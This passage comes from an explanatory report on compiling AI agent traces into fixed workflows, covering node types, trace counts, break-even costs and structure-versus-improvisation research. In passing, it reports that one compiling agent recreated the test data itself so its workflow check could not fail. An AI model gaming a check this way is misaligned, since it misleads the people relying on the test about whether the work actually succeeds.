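Refusing was sensible given these traces, but the ambiguity came partly from how El Yadouni and Li had prepared them. To make tool names consistent, they gave viewing a playlist, adding a song and removing one the same name in the exported logs, and they dropped the song and playlist identifiers. More detailed logs would probably have settled the question. The ban on asking a model also seems too strict for some cases. If a new user writes "add these songs", the request contains the fact that the traces lacked, and a model could read it there.

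A compiler applies the second premise of the argument for freezing when it rejects a task whose evidence does not cover the ways the task varies. But El Yadouni and Li compiled only two of the 56 recurring tasks, and do not report how many of the others their system would accept. They acknowledge that a team would need this figure to decide whether to adopt the system.

### Compute, choose or generate

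García-Carrasco and colleagues first define three types of step, or node, that a finished workflow may contain, based on the values each can produce. An EXECUTE node runs code to compute a value or to read or change something in an app. A DECIDE node selects from a limited set of answers to a question, usually a list declared in the workflow. A GENERATE node produces a value, such as a written explanation or a name extracted from a sentence, without a list to choose from.

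A node's type determines how software can check its result. After an EXECUTE node changes an alarm, code can read the alarm back. For a DECIDE node, code can check that the answer is on the list. For a GENERATE node, code can check only the form of the answer, such as whether a year is a whole number, so a wrong year would pass. A wrong choice from a DECIDE node's list would also pass, but a reviewer can see every possible choice in advance.

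García-Carrasco and colleagues illustrate the types with a simplified workflow for the alarm request:

1. An EXECUTE node lists the user's alarms.
2. A DECIDE node asks a model which of them the user means. The options are the alarms on the list plus "none of these".
3. If the answer is "none of these", a GENERATE node writes an explanation and the run ends.
4. Otherwise, another DECIDE node asks whether the alarm should move earlier or later.
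5. Three EXECUTE nodes set the new time, disable the other alarms and mark the task as complete.

The 16-step workflow that their compiler actually produced has no GENERATE node, and both of its model calls are DECIDE nodes with fixed lists.

A list of options can also come from the app while the workflow runs. Another task was to follow all the artists on Spotify in a given genre with at least a given number of followers. Code can extract the number from the request, but the genre must match one in the app. The workflow reads the available genres and has a model choose among them. This prevents the model from inventing a genre, and the list stays correct if the app adds one.

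The boundary between the types depends partly on the compiler. To remove songs by release date, some compiled workflows extracted the year with a text pattern and others with a GENERATE node. All of these versions passed the tests.

The compiler itself is an agent. It receives the traces, a specification of the three node types and a copy of the simulated apps that contains only the recorded cases. It does not receive a description of the task. It writes a workflow, runs it in the copy, compares the resulting changes with those in the traces and fixes the workflow where they differ. Each of the main compilations took three to five minutes and cost between four and seven cents.

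Early attempts showed that the traces lacked some necessary information. One compilation recreated the artists from the traces as its own data and tested the workflow against them, so the test could not fail. Another made all the right changes but never reported the task as complete. Three compilations from the same traces each required different inputs, because a trace does not distinguish values the agent received at the start from values every future caller will supply. García-Carrasco and colleagues solved these problems by adding written rules about how a workflow connects to its surroundings. These rules are not specific to any task, but people supplied them, and any organization that compiles traces would need its own version.

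### How many traces are enough

García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled workflows for the alarm, artist and song tasks, and tested each on ten cases the compiler had not seen. The workflows solved all 30 cases, and the agent that had produced the traces solved 29. In its one failure, it changed the alarms correctly but returned "22:30" as an answer when the task expected none. The test shows that the workflows could reproduce what the agent did on these tasks with new users and new data. It is not evidence that the workflows are more capable than the agent, and García-Carrasco and colleagues do not claim that they are. Ten successes out of ten on a task are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

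They also compiled each task twice more from the same traces. The nine resulting workflows had between 13 and 20 steps and differed in where they used a model, but each solved all ten of its test cases. Since the same traces can produce different programs, approval of one workflow should not carry over to the next one compiled.

The researchers gave the compiler fewer traces to see how many it needs. With one trace, the artist workflow still solved all ten cases, but the alarm workflow solved four and the song workflow two. With three traces, all three workflows solved all ten. A single alarm trace contains one type of alarm and one direction of change, and the compiler treated both as permanent parts of the procedure. Nothing in the trace showed that another user might want to move the bedtime alarm later.

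These tests don't show that three traces are generally enough. The requests for each task came from one sentence template with a few gaps to fill in, which produced eight different instructions for artists and six each for alarms and songs. The test cases had new users, data and dates, but the researchers made sure that every instruction in them also appeared in the full set of traces. A compiler with three alarm traces had seen at most half of the six instructions, so it probably had to handle some new combinations of familiar parts. It never had to handle a new kind of request, such as "move my alarm, but only on weekdays".

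The number of traces needed depends on how rare the variations are. If one alarm request in 50 mentions weekdays, the chance that three randomly chosen traces include no such request is 0.98³, or about 94%. With ten traces, the chance is still 82%. You need about 150 traces for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such request.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, give a general version of this calculation. They build diagrams of which action can follow which. Suppose there are r such transitions, and each has a probability of at least p of appearing in a given trace. Then

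N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

traces are enough to see every transition at least once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a software-engineering agent with 51 transitions, the rarest of which appears in about 1% of traces, this gives 693 traces for a 95% chance. The formula assumes that the traces are independent and come from the same mix of requests as future work. It is a cautious estimate, and in practice the diagrams settled sooner. But it also covers only transitions between actions. A workflow can contain every transition and still treat an input as a constant.

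A team does not need to record every rare case before it turns a task into a fixed workflow. If it knows that some requests mention weekdays, it can add that case by hand or have the workflow reject such requests. The traces contain only cases that have already come up.

### Paths the agent did not take

Even many traces of a task don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An earlier version of El Yadouni and Li's paper mistakenly stated that the workflow needed two ways to find a recipient, because the Venmo traces contained both. They then ran each way separately and found that the phone's contacts worked for all three requests. The workflow had failed one test for lack of a recipient because of where the agent happened to look. If the agent had always used the phone's contacts, a simpler workflow would have passed every test.

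Their first correction was also wrong. They said the Venmo friends list worked for only one of the requests, but their test program had searched without a name and read only the first page of results. After they fixed the program, the list worked for two. They conclude that traces record "which path an agent *took*, not which would have *worked*".

Collecting more traces may not solve this, for a theoretical reason. Cho and colleagues point out that traces contain only positive examples, meaning things the agent did. A 1967 result by Gold implies that such examples are not enough, in general, to identify the process that generated them. Suppose that in the traces, wake-up alarms always move earlier and bedtime alarms always move later. These traces fit equally well with a rule that allows only those two changes and a rule that allows any alarm to move either way. An example of a forbidden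 change would distinguish the two rules, but logs of what agents did rarely include one.

A regular pattern may also come from the software around the agent. Cho and colleagues built one diagram from the traces of four different models on a set of customer-service tasks, and it fit the behavior of each model perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shaped the pattern more than the choice of model did. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) similarly notes that a trace can show a repeated action but not whether the model chose it or the surrounding software enforced it. For instance, if every trace contains a confirmation before a payment, an engineer might mistake a safeguard the company required for one of the agent's habits and remove it.

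The direct way to find out whether a step matters is to run the task without it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They propose restoring the agent and its surroundings to an earlier point, changing only the suspected cause and continuing from there. An engineer could test the second alarm listing the same way by restoring the run to the point just before it, adding a new alarm, skipping the listing and seeing whether the new alarm stays on.

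It can be hard to restore an earlier point in a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when failures were rare and in 20 when failures were more common. The differences disappeared once the saved states included the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls would fail.

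PreAct reruns each newly compiled program from a clean starting point before storing it. This has caught errors, such as a program that filled in the contact form and pressed "Save" without a contact appearing in the phone. Li notes that the same check is unsafe for a task that sends a message or charges a card, because the test would send the message or charge the card again.

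## How often a task must recur

Building a workflow costs money before the workflow has saved any, so a task has to recur often enough to repay the cost. That is the first premise of the argument for freezing. Let C be the cost of building the workflow, a the cost of one agent run and r the cost of one workflow run. After n runs, the agent has cost na in total, and the workflow has cost C + nr. The two totals are equal when n reaches the break-even count:

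n* = C / (a − r)

García-Carrasco and colleagues measured all three costs for their artist, alarm and song tasks, using a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as both the agent and the compiler. Their C includes the cost of the agent runs that supplied the traces.

| Task | Building cost C | Agent run a | Workflow run r | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | $0.110 | $0.002247 | $0.000023 | 50 |
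| Alarms | $0.063 | $0.001573 | $0.000034 | 41 |
| Songs | $0.126 | $0.004111 | $0 | 31 |

Across the three tasks, the median agent run cost $0.002276 and took 46 seconds, while the median workflow run cost $0.000023 and took 0.6 seconds. The workflow's running cost is so low that it hardly affects how many times a task must recur to justify building one. When DeepSeek handled the workflows' remaining model calls instead of a small model built for such choices, the workflows cost about seven times as much to run. That would raise the number of runs needed for the artist task only from 50 to about 53.

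C matters much more. Recording the traces made up between a third and three fifths of it, because the researchers ran the agent 14 to 17 times per task to produce traces for compilation. A team that already has traces from ordinary work pays only for the compilation, which lowers the break-even counts to 32, 27 and 13. The workflows recover the time spent on compilation even sooner than the money. Compiling took a few minutes and each workflow run saved between 37 and 61 seconds, so four to seven runs were enough.

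A task may not recur even 50 times. The benchmark generated only 24 to 27 distinct cases of each task, so none of the three workflows would have broken even if each case had come up once.

Other experiments have produced lower counts. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, studied agents that operate a screen as a person would, on tasks such as adding a phone contact or posting a comment. These agents read a screenshot at every step, which makes each run expensive. The compiled programs that worked broke even after 2 to 16 uses, or 5 to 19 counting the three agent runs that supplied the traces. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) reports that compiling the steps in agents' written skills broke even after a median of 1.3 reuses per task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 with Claude Opus 4.8. In *SkillSmith* (2026), compiling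 a skill took only about 3,100 tokens and 13 seconds, so a single use could often make up for it, but an agent still had to do much of the task.

These counts are not directly comparable, because the studies compiled different things and included different costs.

### Failed attempts and human review

The counts also leave out failed attempts. Nine of Ming and colleagues' 20 recorded attempts produced no usable program, and in some of these the compiler used many tokens trying to repair its program. With one of the models, DeepSeek Flash, the median failed attempt used the equivalent of 1.7 million tokens, compared with about 260,000 for a successful one. Harder tasks may account for some of that difference.

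If a share p of attempts succeeds and each failure costs F, the expected cost of getting one working program is

C + (1/p − 1)F

assuming that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs six times as much as a success, the expected cost is 7C, and the break-even count is seven times higher. A task that has already defeated the compiler once may well do so again, which would make the true figure worse.

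*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows how much the cost of building a skill can depend on whether failed work is counted. It describes skills for agents in a simulated physical environment. The most expensive skill cost about $8 to build if only the successful work is counted. But it took 20 compilation campaigns and $384 to produce seven working skills, or $55 each, and another three campaigns cost $278 without producing one.

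None of these figures includes people's time, although the argument for freezing depends on someone checking the workflow before it runs. If an engineer's review of the artist workflow costs $50, C rises from $0.11 to $50.11, and the break-even count rises from 50 to about 22,500. The workflow would then take more than six years to repay its cost at ten requests a day, or about three weeks at a thousand a day.

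The same review can pay off after far fewer runs if people also have to supervise the agent. At $50 an hour, a person who spends one minute checking each agent run adds about 83 cents to a, the cost of each run. If the approved workflow can run without that check, the break-even count falls from 22,500 to 60. With a cheap model, the count depends mainly on how much human attention each version needs, so a team that compares only its model bills will probably misjudge it.

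### Changes and mistakes

A workflow stops saving money when the task or the software around it changes. Suppose a team has to rebuild the workflow every N runs. Over that period, freezing costs C + Nr and the agent costs Na, so freezing saves money only if N exceeds the break-even count. The average saving per run is

(a − r) − C/N

If the artist workflow lasted 100 runs, rebuilding it would use up half the saving. If it lasted 40, the agent would be cheaper, even if the company received a million such requests a year. If every rebuild needed another $50 review, the workflow would have to last about 22,500 runs to break even. A small repair may cost much less than a new workflow, but the team still has to recover the cost of the repair before the next change.

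Ming and colleagues describe the same risk as a probability h that an interface change breaks the program on any given run, so the program lasts 1/h runs on average. They also account for runs in which the program fails for another reason and an agent has to take over. The user then pays for both the program run and the agent. If a share f of runs ends this way, the saving per run falls to (1 − f)a − r. If one run in five fell back to the agent, the artist workflow would break even after 62 runs instead of 50.

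That calculation assumes that the program notices its failures. A mistake that nobody notices in time can cost far more than a model call, so the formula also needs a term for mistakes. Let L be the cost of a mistake, and let e and w be the shares of agent runs and workflow runs that make one. The saving per run is then

a − r + (e − w)L

The extra term can favor either side. On 180 matched inputs, Ming and colleagues' programs completed 178 tasks and the agents completed 157, though the agents ran on a somewhat different phone emulator setup. If each failure cost $1 to fix, the programs' higher completion rate would save about 12 cents per run, more than 50 times what the artist workflow saves on model calls.

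The opposite case is harder to detect. The artist workflow saves about a fifth of a cent per run, so one additional $100 mistake in every 45,000 runs would cancel the saving. A test on ten cases, or even a few hundred, could not rule out a difference that small. If a mistake could be expensive, a saving this small is a poor reason to freeze the workflow, and the team should choose whichever version is less likely to make one.

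### What cheaper models change

Cheaper models don't necessarily make freezing less worthwhile, because they lower the cost of compiling as well as the cost of an agent run. If the price of every model call fell by 90%, a, r and C would all fall by 90%, and the count for the artist workflow would stay at 50.

Human review does not get cheaper when models do. With $50 of review, the same fall in model prices would raise the count from 22,500 to about 225,000. Cheaper models therefore weaken the financial case for freezing mainly when people do much of the work of building the workflow. If people also check every agent run, their time makes up most of a as well, and the price of the model hardly matters.

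A discount can also lower an agent's costs without lowering a workflow's. The discount for cached text cut the average cost of García-Carrasco and colleagues' agent from about 3 cents per run to a quarter of a cent, but the workflows gained nothing because they do not reread long conversations. If C stayed the same, such a discount would make the break-even count about 11 times higher. In practice C would fall too, since agents also produce the traces and do the compiling.

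A more expensive model can also raise the number of reuses needed to break even. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, each reuse of the whole set of compiled skills saved $64 with Sonnet and $79 with Opus. But the compilation cost rose faster than the saving, so the overall break-even count went from 1.1 reuses to 1.5. A team can use a strong model to compile the workflow and a cheap one for the residual calls. The strong model adds to C but may reduce the number of failed attempts.

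### When future demand is unknown

A team often has to decide whether to build a fixed procedure before it knows how many more requests will come. Computer scientists study this choice as the ski-rental problem, which *Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (2026) traces to research on computer caches. A skier can rent skis each day or buy a pair, but does not know how many days they will ski. A simple rule is to rent until the total rent paid equals the purchase price, and then buy.

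For an agent, the equivalent of rent is a − r, the extra cost of each agent run over a workflow run. The team keeps using the agent until this extra spending reaches C, which happens at the break-even count, and then builds the workflow.

If the requests stop before that point, the team never builds a workflow, which turns out to be the cheapest choice. Now suppose that there are D requests in total and D is greater than n*. The team pays for n* agent runs, the workflow, and D − n* workflow runs:

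n*a + C + (D − n*)r = 2C + Dr

The total simplifies because the first n* runs cost C more with the agent than they would have with the workflow. With hindsight, the team would have built the workflow at the start and paid C + Dr. The rule therefore wastes at most C, and its total cost is less than twice the lowest possible cost, apart from rounding to whole runs.

In the worst case for the artist task, requests stop just after the team builds the workflow, and the team has spent about 22 cents when 11 would have been enough. For 1,000 requests, the rule costs about 24 cents, compared with 13 cents for building the workflow at the start and $2.25 for using the agent throughout.

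According to *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023), no rule that always buys on the same day has a better worst-case guarantee than the simple rule. Choosing the day at random can lower the expected cost to about 1.58 times the best possible. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (Cui and Dinitz, 2025) studies the version closest to freezing an agent's behavior into a fixed procedure, in which buying reduces the daily cost without eliminating it. It notes that the classical random strategy has a fairly large chance of doing worse than the simple rule in any one case. A team with only one task to decide on may therefore prefer the certainty of the simple rule.

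The rule is for teams that know nothing about future demand. A team that expects to produce the same report every working day for a year has no reason to wait for the fiftieth run. But waiting has a benefit for agents that it doesn't have for skiers, because every agent run leaves a trace that the compiler can use.

The simple rule also assumes that building the workflow will succeed. PACE, a system by Ming and colleagues, compiles a task only if the expected future savings exceed the expected cost of getting a working program, including failed attempts. It predicts that a task that first appeared a while ago will come up about as many more times as it already has. This makes PACE's test close to the ski-rental rule, with a higher C. A separate limit keeps total spending within 125% of what the agent alone would have cost.

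The researchers tested PACE in simulations that combined measured costs with the order of events in hospital, business and Wikipedia logs. Across 12 combinations of logs and models, PACE cost 17% less on average than using the agent for everything. In all 12, a policy that tried to compile each task once, as soon as it had three traces, cost more than never compiling. These results depend on how the researchers matched costs to the tasks in the logs. When they made the most frequent tasks expensive and difficult to compile, PACE cost about 1.5% more than the agent alone. A frequent task is a good candidate for freezing only if the compiler can compile it at a reasonable cost.

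### Rules and standards in law

Lawmakers also have to choose between deciding in advance and leaving decisions to be made case by case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, calls a law a rule if lawmakers specify its content before people act, and a standard if they leave this to courts afterward. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid the release of hazardous substances and let a court determine whether a particular substance was hazardous.

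The rule takes more work to create, because someone has to study the substances first, but it saves effort every time a business or a court consults the list. In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), Kaplow explains that this extra work is done once, while the benefits of a rule "may arise often or almost never". It is therefore worth specifying how the many small dry cleaners should dispose of their chemicals, but perhaps not how to dispose of a substance that hardly anyone uses.

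This is the same break-even argument, with the lawmakers' study as C. A team should count only the tasks that are alike enough to share a procedure. Kaplow notes that courts hear many negligence cases, but some kinds involve situations so unusual that nobody could have usefully written a rule for them. Similarly, a company may receive 5,000 complaints a month, of which only requests for refunds on late deliveries are alike enough to share a workflow. The relevant frequency is the number of those requests.

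Kaplow is more skeptical of waiting than the ski-rental rule might suggest. A court that sets a precedent turns part of a standard into a rule, but until then everyone has to manage without its guidance. The main reason to wait is to gather information, but Kaplow argues that commissioning a study is often faster than waiting for cases to reach a court. A team could likewise run its agent on realistic test requests instead of waiting for real ones, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did. This costs more at the start, but the team can begin saving earlier.

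Frequency also affects how much care to put into writing a rule. Kaplow argues that lawmakers should put more effort into formulating a rule the more often it will apply. A $50 review of a workflow that will run 100 times costs 50 cents per run, while a $5,000 review of one that will run a million times costs half a cent, and a small improvement in reliability could easily be worth that.

### Why rare tasks may still deserve a manual

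Zollo and Winter seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They expect codification to have a greater advantage over plain experience when tasks are rare, partly because people remember frequent tasks better and so learn more from doing them. Meetings and manuals also become harder to manage as a task becomes more frequent, because gathering everyone after each occurrence is difficult.

The limited evidence Zollo and Winter cite from bank acquisitions and hospital re-engineering fits this view. In a study of quality improvement projects in manufacturing, Mukherjee, Lapré and Van Wassenhove found that learning by thinking and learning by doing were equally important. Zollo and Winter suggest that experience may become as effective as deliberate learning as tasks become more frequent, but acquisitions, re-engineering and quality improvement also differ in many other ways.

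Zollo and Winter acknowledge the tension with the cost argument in a footnote to their 1999 working paper. They call it a "potential paradox", because a frequent task would seem to justify the one-time cost of codifying it, provided that people follow the procedure.

The contradiction disappears once you separate saving on execution from learning about the task. The break-even formula compares a workflow with an agent as a way to get the work done, and the workflow's benefit grows with every run. Zollo and Winter compare codification with experience as a way to learn, and much of the learning they are interested in takes place while people write the manual. A workflow for a daily task can save many times the effort it took to build, even if the people who write it learn little.

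A rare task may be worth learning from even if it isn't worth turning into a fixed procedure. Suppose a company uses an agent once a year to move its customer accounts to a new billing system. Five runs in five years probably won't justify building and carefully reviewing a workflow. But if last year's move charged some customers twice, spending an afternoon working out why could prevent the same mistake next year, which may save thousands of dollars. The company can give the agent those findings as written advice, without requiring it to follow fixed steps.

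A frequent task soon produces many traces that people can compare. A yearly task, such as a move, produces only one a year, and the people involved may be the only ones who know why they did it that way. They should write down their reasons before they forget them.

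## How predictable the work must be

A task that comes up a thousand times a month can still be a poor candidate for a fixed workflow if every case needs different steps. The second premise of the argument for freezing therefore requires the variation between cases to have a pattern. Firms face a similar question when they decide how much of their work to govern with rules. *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) studies this question with a computer simulation of a firm pursuing business opportunities. The paper defines structure as constraint on action, so a firm with more structure resembles an agent with more of its behavior frozen.

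### Ten bits and a limited amount of attention

Each opportunity in the simulation is a string of ten bits, which stand for features that the firm's actions have to match. The firm's rules are also ten positions long. A 0 or 1 in a rule fixes the action at that position, and a question mark leaves it to improvisation, which the simulation treats as a coin flip. In the paper's example, the firm applies the rule 0?1?10???0 to the opportunity 0110101010:

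| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule | 0 | ? | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | ? | ? | 0 |
| Action taken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Match | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

All five fixed actions and two of the five improvised ones match. The firm needed six matches and has seven, so it captures the opportunity and earns the payoff.

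Improvising takes more attention than following a rule, because people have to work out what to do. In the simulation, an improvised action takes ten units of attention. A fixed action takes one, and so does checking a rule against an opportunity. The attempt above therefore takes 56 units. The firm has 2,800 units per time step, enough for 50 such attempts or about 250 attempts with a completely fixed rule.

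If an attempt fails, the opportunity stays available for about 20 time steps on average, and the firm can try again. Much of the benefit of improvising comes from these retries. Suppose the bits are random and the firm needs six matches. A single attempt succeeds 38% of the time, whether a rule fixes all ten actions or the firm flips a coin for each. But if a fixed rule fails once, it will fail every time against that opportunity, while five rounds of coin flips have a 91% chance of at least one success.

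### What changes the best amount of structure

Davis and colleagues varied the number of fixed positions from one to ten and averaged 50 runs for each. Performance peaked at three and fell more steeply with too little structure than with too much. They attribute the difference to extra structure saving attention, which partly makes up for the narrower range of opportunities a firm can capture. They conclude that it is safer to err on the side of too much structure.

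The paper measures steepness by drawing a straight line from the peak to each end of the scale and comparing the slopes. With the peak at three, the left line spans two positions and the right line spans seven, so the left line would be steeper even if the firm did equally badly at both ends. The result shows that each missing rule hurts the firm more on average than each surplus one, but not that freezing everything is better than freezing almost nothing.

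The researchers then varied four features of the environment separately, holding the other three at moderate values.

| Feature | Meaning in the simulation | Effect of an increase | Best amount of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | New opportunities per time step | Better performance at every level of structure | Unchanged |
| Complexity | Number of actions that must match | Worse performance | Unchanged |
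| Ambiguity | Share of features the firm misperceives | Lower peak, with more structures close to it | Unchanged |
| Unpredictability | Lack of pattern in the bits | Narrower peak | Lower |

Only unpredictability changed how much structure was best. This is useful because people often call work unpredictable when it is really fast, complex or unclear. A help desk that resets 500 passwords a day is busy, but the resets are all alike. A payroll run has many parts, but they follow the same rules each month. A badly scanned invoice is hard to read, but once someone has read it, the accounts department knows what to do.

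For AI agents, the other three features can still affect the decision in ways the simulation leaves out. Speed helps a workflow reach its break-even count sooner. Ambiguity can be a reason to keep a model for reading the request, since a model can interpret an odd phrase or, unlike the simulated firm, ask the customer what it means.

### Why a pattern helps

The simulation measures unpredictability by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If p is the probability that a bit is 1, then

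U = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 0 when every bit is the same and 1 when both values are equally likely. Davis and colleagues assume that a firm has roughly adjusted its rules to its environment, so they give the rules the same mix of 1s and 0s as the opportunities. A fixed action matches if both bits are 1 or both are 0, which has probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of 1s. For a 70/30 split, this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. For a 50/50 split, it is 0.5, so the rule does no better than chance.

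A small advantage on each bit adds up over ten bits. The last column below gives the chance that a completely fixed rule matches at least six of the ten bits of a new opportunity.

| Split of bits | Unpredictability U | Chance that a fixed action matches | Chance of at least six matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 81% |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 98% |

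An improvised action matches half the time in every row. When the pattern is strong, adding structure therefore makes mistakes smaller and eliminates the largest ones. A firm can then do about equally well with many different amounts of structure. When there is no pattern, large mistakes happen at every level of structure, and a firm does noticeably worse if it departs even slightly from the best level.

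The paper also gives a simplified formula. Efficiency grows with the amount of structure x, but more and more slowly, so the researchers represent it as ln(x). Flexibility falls quickly at first and then levels off, so they use 1/x. Performance is the product of the two:

A(x) = ln(x)/x

The curve ln(x)/x, where x is the amount of structure, has slope (1 − ln x)/x², which is zero at x = e, or about 2.7. The curve rises from 0 at x = 1 to 0.37 at this peak, then falls only to 0.23 at x = 10. With unpredictability u included, the formula becomes ln(ux)/(ux), which peaks at x = e/u, so doubling the unpredictability halves the best amount of structure.

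The formula illustrates the simulation's results but is not independent evidence for them. The researchers also tried other functions, including straight lines, which did not reproduce the results. The formula's peak is equally high for every value of u, so it does not reflect the part of their account where they argue that even a well-run firm captures few opportunities when the environment is very unpredictable. The value 2.7 is a position on the scale of a ten-bit model, so it does not indicate how many steps of a real task to freeze.

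### When the improviser is good

The largest difference between the simulated firm and an AI agent is that the firm improvises by guessing, while an agent looks at the case before it acts. In the simulation, a fixed action is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half, so on a single attempt it is never less accurate than a guess. But if an agent chooses correctly 95% of the time, a fixed action has to be right in more than 95% of cases to be more accurate. Under the simulation's rules, that would take a split of about 97.5 to 2.5 between the two values. A better rule, which always picks the more common value, would still need a split of more than 95 to 5.

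Davis and colleagues expect that more skilled improvisation would give similar results, based on tests that varied how much attention an improvised action takes. Skill probably matters more than those tests suggest. An agent that got each bit right 95% of the time could improvise all ten bits and match at least six in over 99.9% of attempts. With 2,800 units of attention, it could make 27 attempts per time step, while only 0.6 to 1.4 new opportunities arrived per step in the reported tests of speed. It would capture nearly every opportunity, so rules could help only by saving attention.

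The advice to err toward structure therefore depends heavily on how badly the improviser performs. It may be sound for a weak model, but with a capable one the remaining reasons to add structure are mostly cost, speed and ease of checking. The cost difference can be much larger than the simulation's ratio of ten to one. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that the median agent run cost about 98 times as much as a workflow run. But unlike the simulated firm, which cannot buy more attention, a company can usually buy more model calls.

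The simulation also assumes that the firm has already learned its rules and that each rule suits at least some opportunities. A compiler has to infer its rules from traces and can get them wrong, as one did when it had only one alarm request to learn from. Davis and colleagues suggest that even inaccurate structure can help because it leaves people less to improvise. They cite the organization theorist Karl Weick's account of soldiers who found their way through the Alps with a map of the Pyrenees. A wrong map may help soldiers who would otherwise wander, but it is more likely to mislead someone who can already see the path.

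Finally, a failed attempt in the simulation only uses up attention. An agent that pays the wrong person may not get another try, so for irreversible actions the accuracy of the first attempt matters most, whichever method is used.

### Variation that is not unpredictability

Entropy also has to be applied differently to a workflow. Code can read the request before it acts, so the relevant entropy is the uncertainty that remains after the code has used all the information available to it. Suppose half of all alarm requests move the alarm earlier and half move it later. Without the wording of the request, the direction has the maximum entropy of 1. But if the user always writes "earlier" or "later", a program can read the word and choose correctly every time.

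This explains why the song workflow compiled by García-Carrasco and colleagues needed no model, while the artist workflow still needed one to match the genre. The researchers found that the number of model calls depended on what the request left unspecified, not on how many steps the workflow had.

Sometimes the pattern is in an unexpected place. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) describe automating the download of breast-imaging reports from a Brazilian laboratory's website. The titles in the list of exams followed no standard, and some entries showed no information. The team then found that it could display each report's text beside the list. Ordinary code could check that text for phrases that reliably distinguished the reports from similarly named letters about surgery.

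An agent's traces can vary because of the agent as well as the work. *STRIDE* (2025), a framework for deciding whether a task needs an agent, separates variation caused by the model, by its tools and by the work. For example, the model might write a different greeting each time, or a tool might change its response format. *STRIDE* counts only variation from the work, such as inputs that require different branches, as a reason to use an agent.

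Running the same task repeatedly can show how much variation the model adds. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) did this for 19 tasks, from looking up a contact to vague requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Agents tended to use the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. According to *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), which summarizes the results for six models, the average similarity was about 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments.

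The request and the data were the same in every run, so differences between the runs are weak evidence of how much the work itself varies. They don't establish that a workflow should fix the order of steps and leave the arguments to a model. For example, an agent might search for the same email with three different phrases, any of which would work in every future case. To find out whether a step has a pattern, a team has to compare the correct actions across different cases. If only the agent's choices vary, fixing the step in the workflow removes unnecessary variation.

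### Evidence from industries

Several studies of firms fit the view that predictable work suits more structure. As Davis and colleagues summarize them, Eisenhardt and Tabrizi found that planning and well-defined steps made product development faster and more effective in the stable mainframe industry, while improvisation worked better for personal computers. Pisano found a similar contrast between chemicals and biotechnology. Rowley, Behrens and Krackhardt found that successful steel firms had dense, structured networks of alliances, while successful semiconductor firms had looser ones.

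These comparisons cannot show that unpredictability was the cause. Biotechnology also differs from chemicals in complexity and ambiguity, and personal computers changed faster than mainframes. The simulation was built partly to separate these features. The field studies support using less structure in more dynamic industries, but the claim that only unpredictability matters comes from the simulation.

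### Experiments with scripts and agents

The laboratory website is a good test of regular work. Schulz and colleagues used a script and an agent to download reports for the same 69 patients, then repeated the test a week later. The two rounds had 142 reports to download in total.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports downloaded | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
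| Overall accuracy | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients were the same. The script's errors came from a bug that sometimes selected the wrong part of the page, and they stopped after the researchers fixed it. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so a current agent might well match the script's accuracy. The website's layout did not change during the study, so the agent had no chance to benefit from its flexibility.

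*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) included a task that looks much less regular, copying employee data into a web form whose fields moved after every round. A script built with UiPath, a tool for automating office software, succeeded in all ten runs. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 found the right fields wherever they moved, but its software froze before it could finish, and the researchers ran it only once. The script probably succeeded because the fields kept recognizable labels when they moved. If so, the form was unpredictable only to a program that located fields by their position.

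The scripts also succeeded in every run of the other two tasks. The agent completed nine of ten runs when watching a stock price and six of ten when reading invoices. However, the invoice script took about four hours to build, while the agent's prompt took about 15 minutes to write. The agent was an early test version of a tool from 2025, so these results are better evidence that scripts can handle orderly variation than that agents cannot.

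Searching documents for an answer can be less regular, because what to look for next may depend on what the last search found. *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG* (Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet, 2026) compared a fixed procedure of one search followed by an answer with an adaptive system that could split a question into parts, check its own answer and retry up to twice. It tested both on questions about a small set of technical documents and on questions that require combining facts from several sources.

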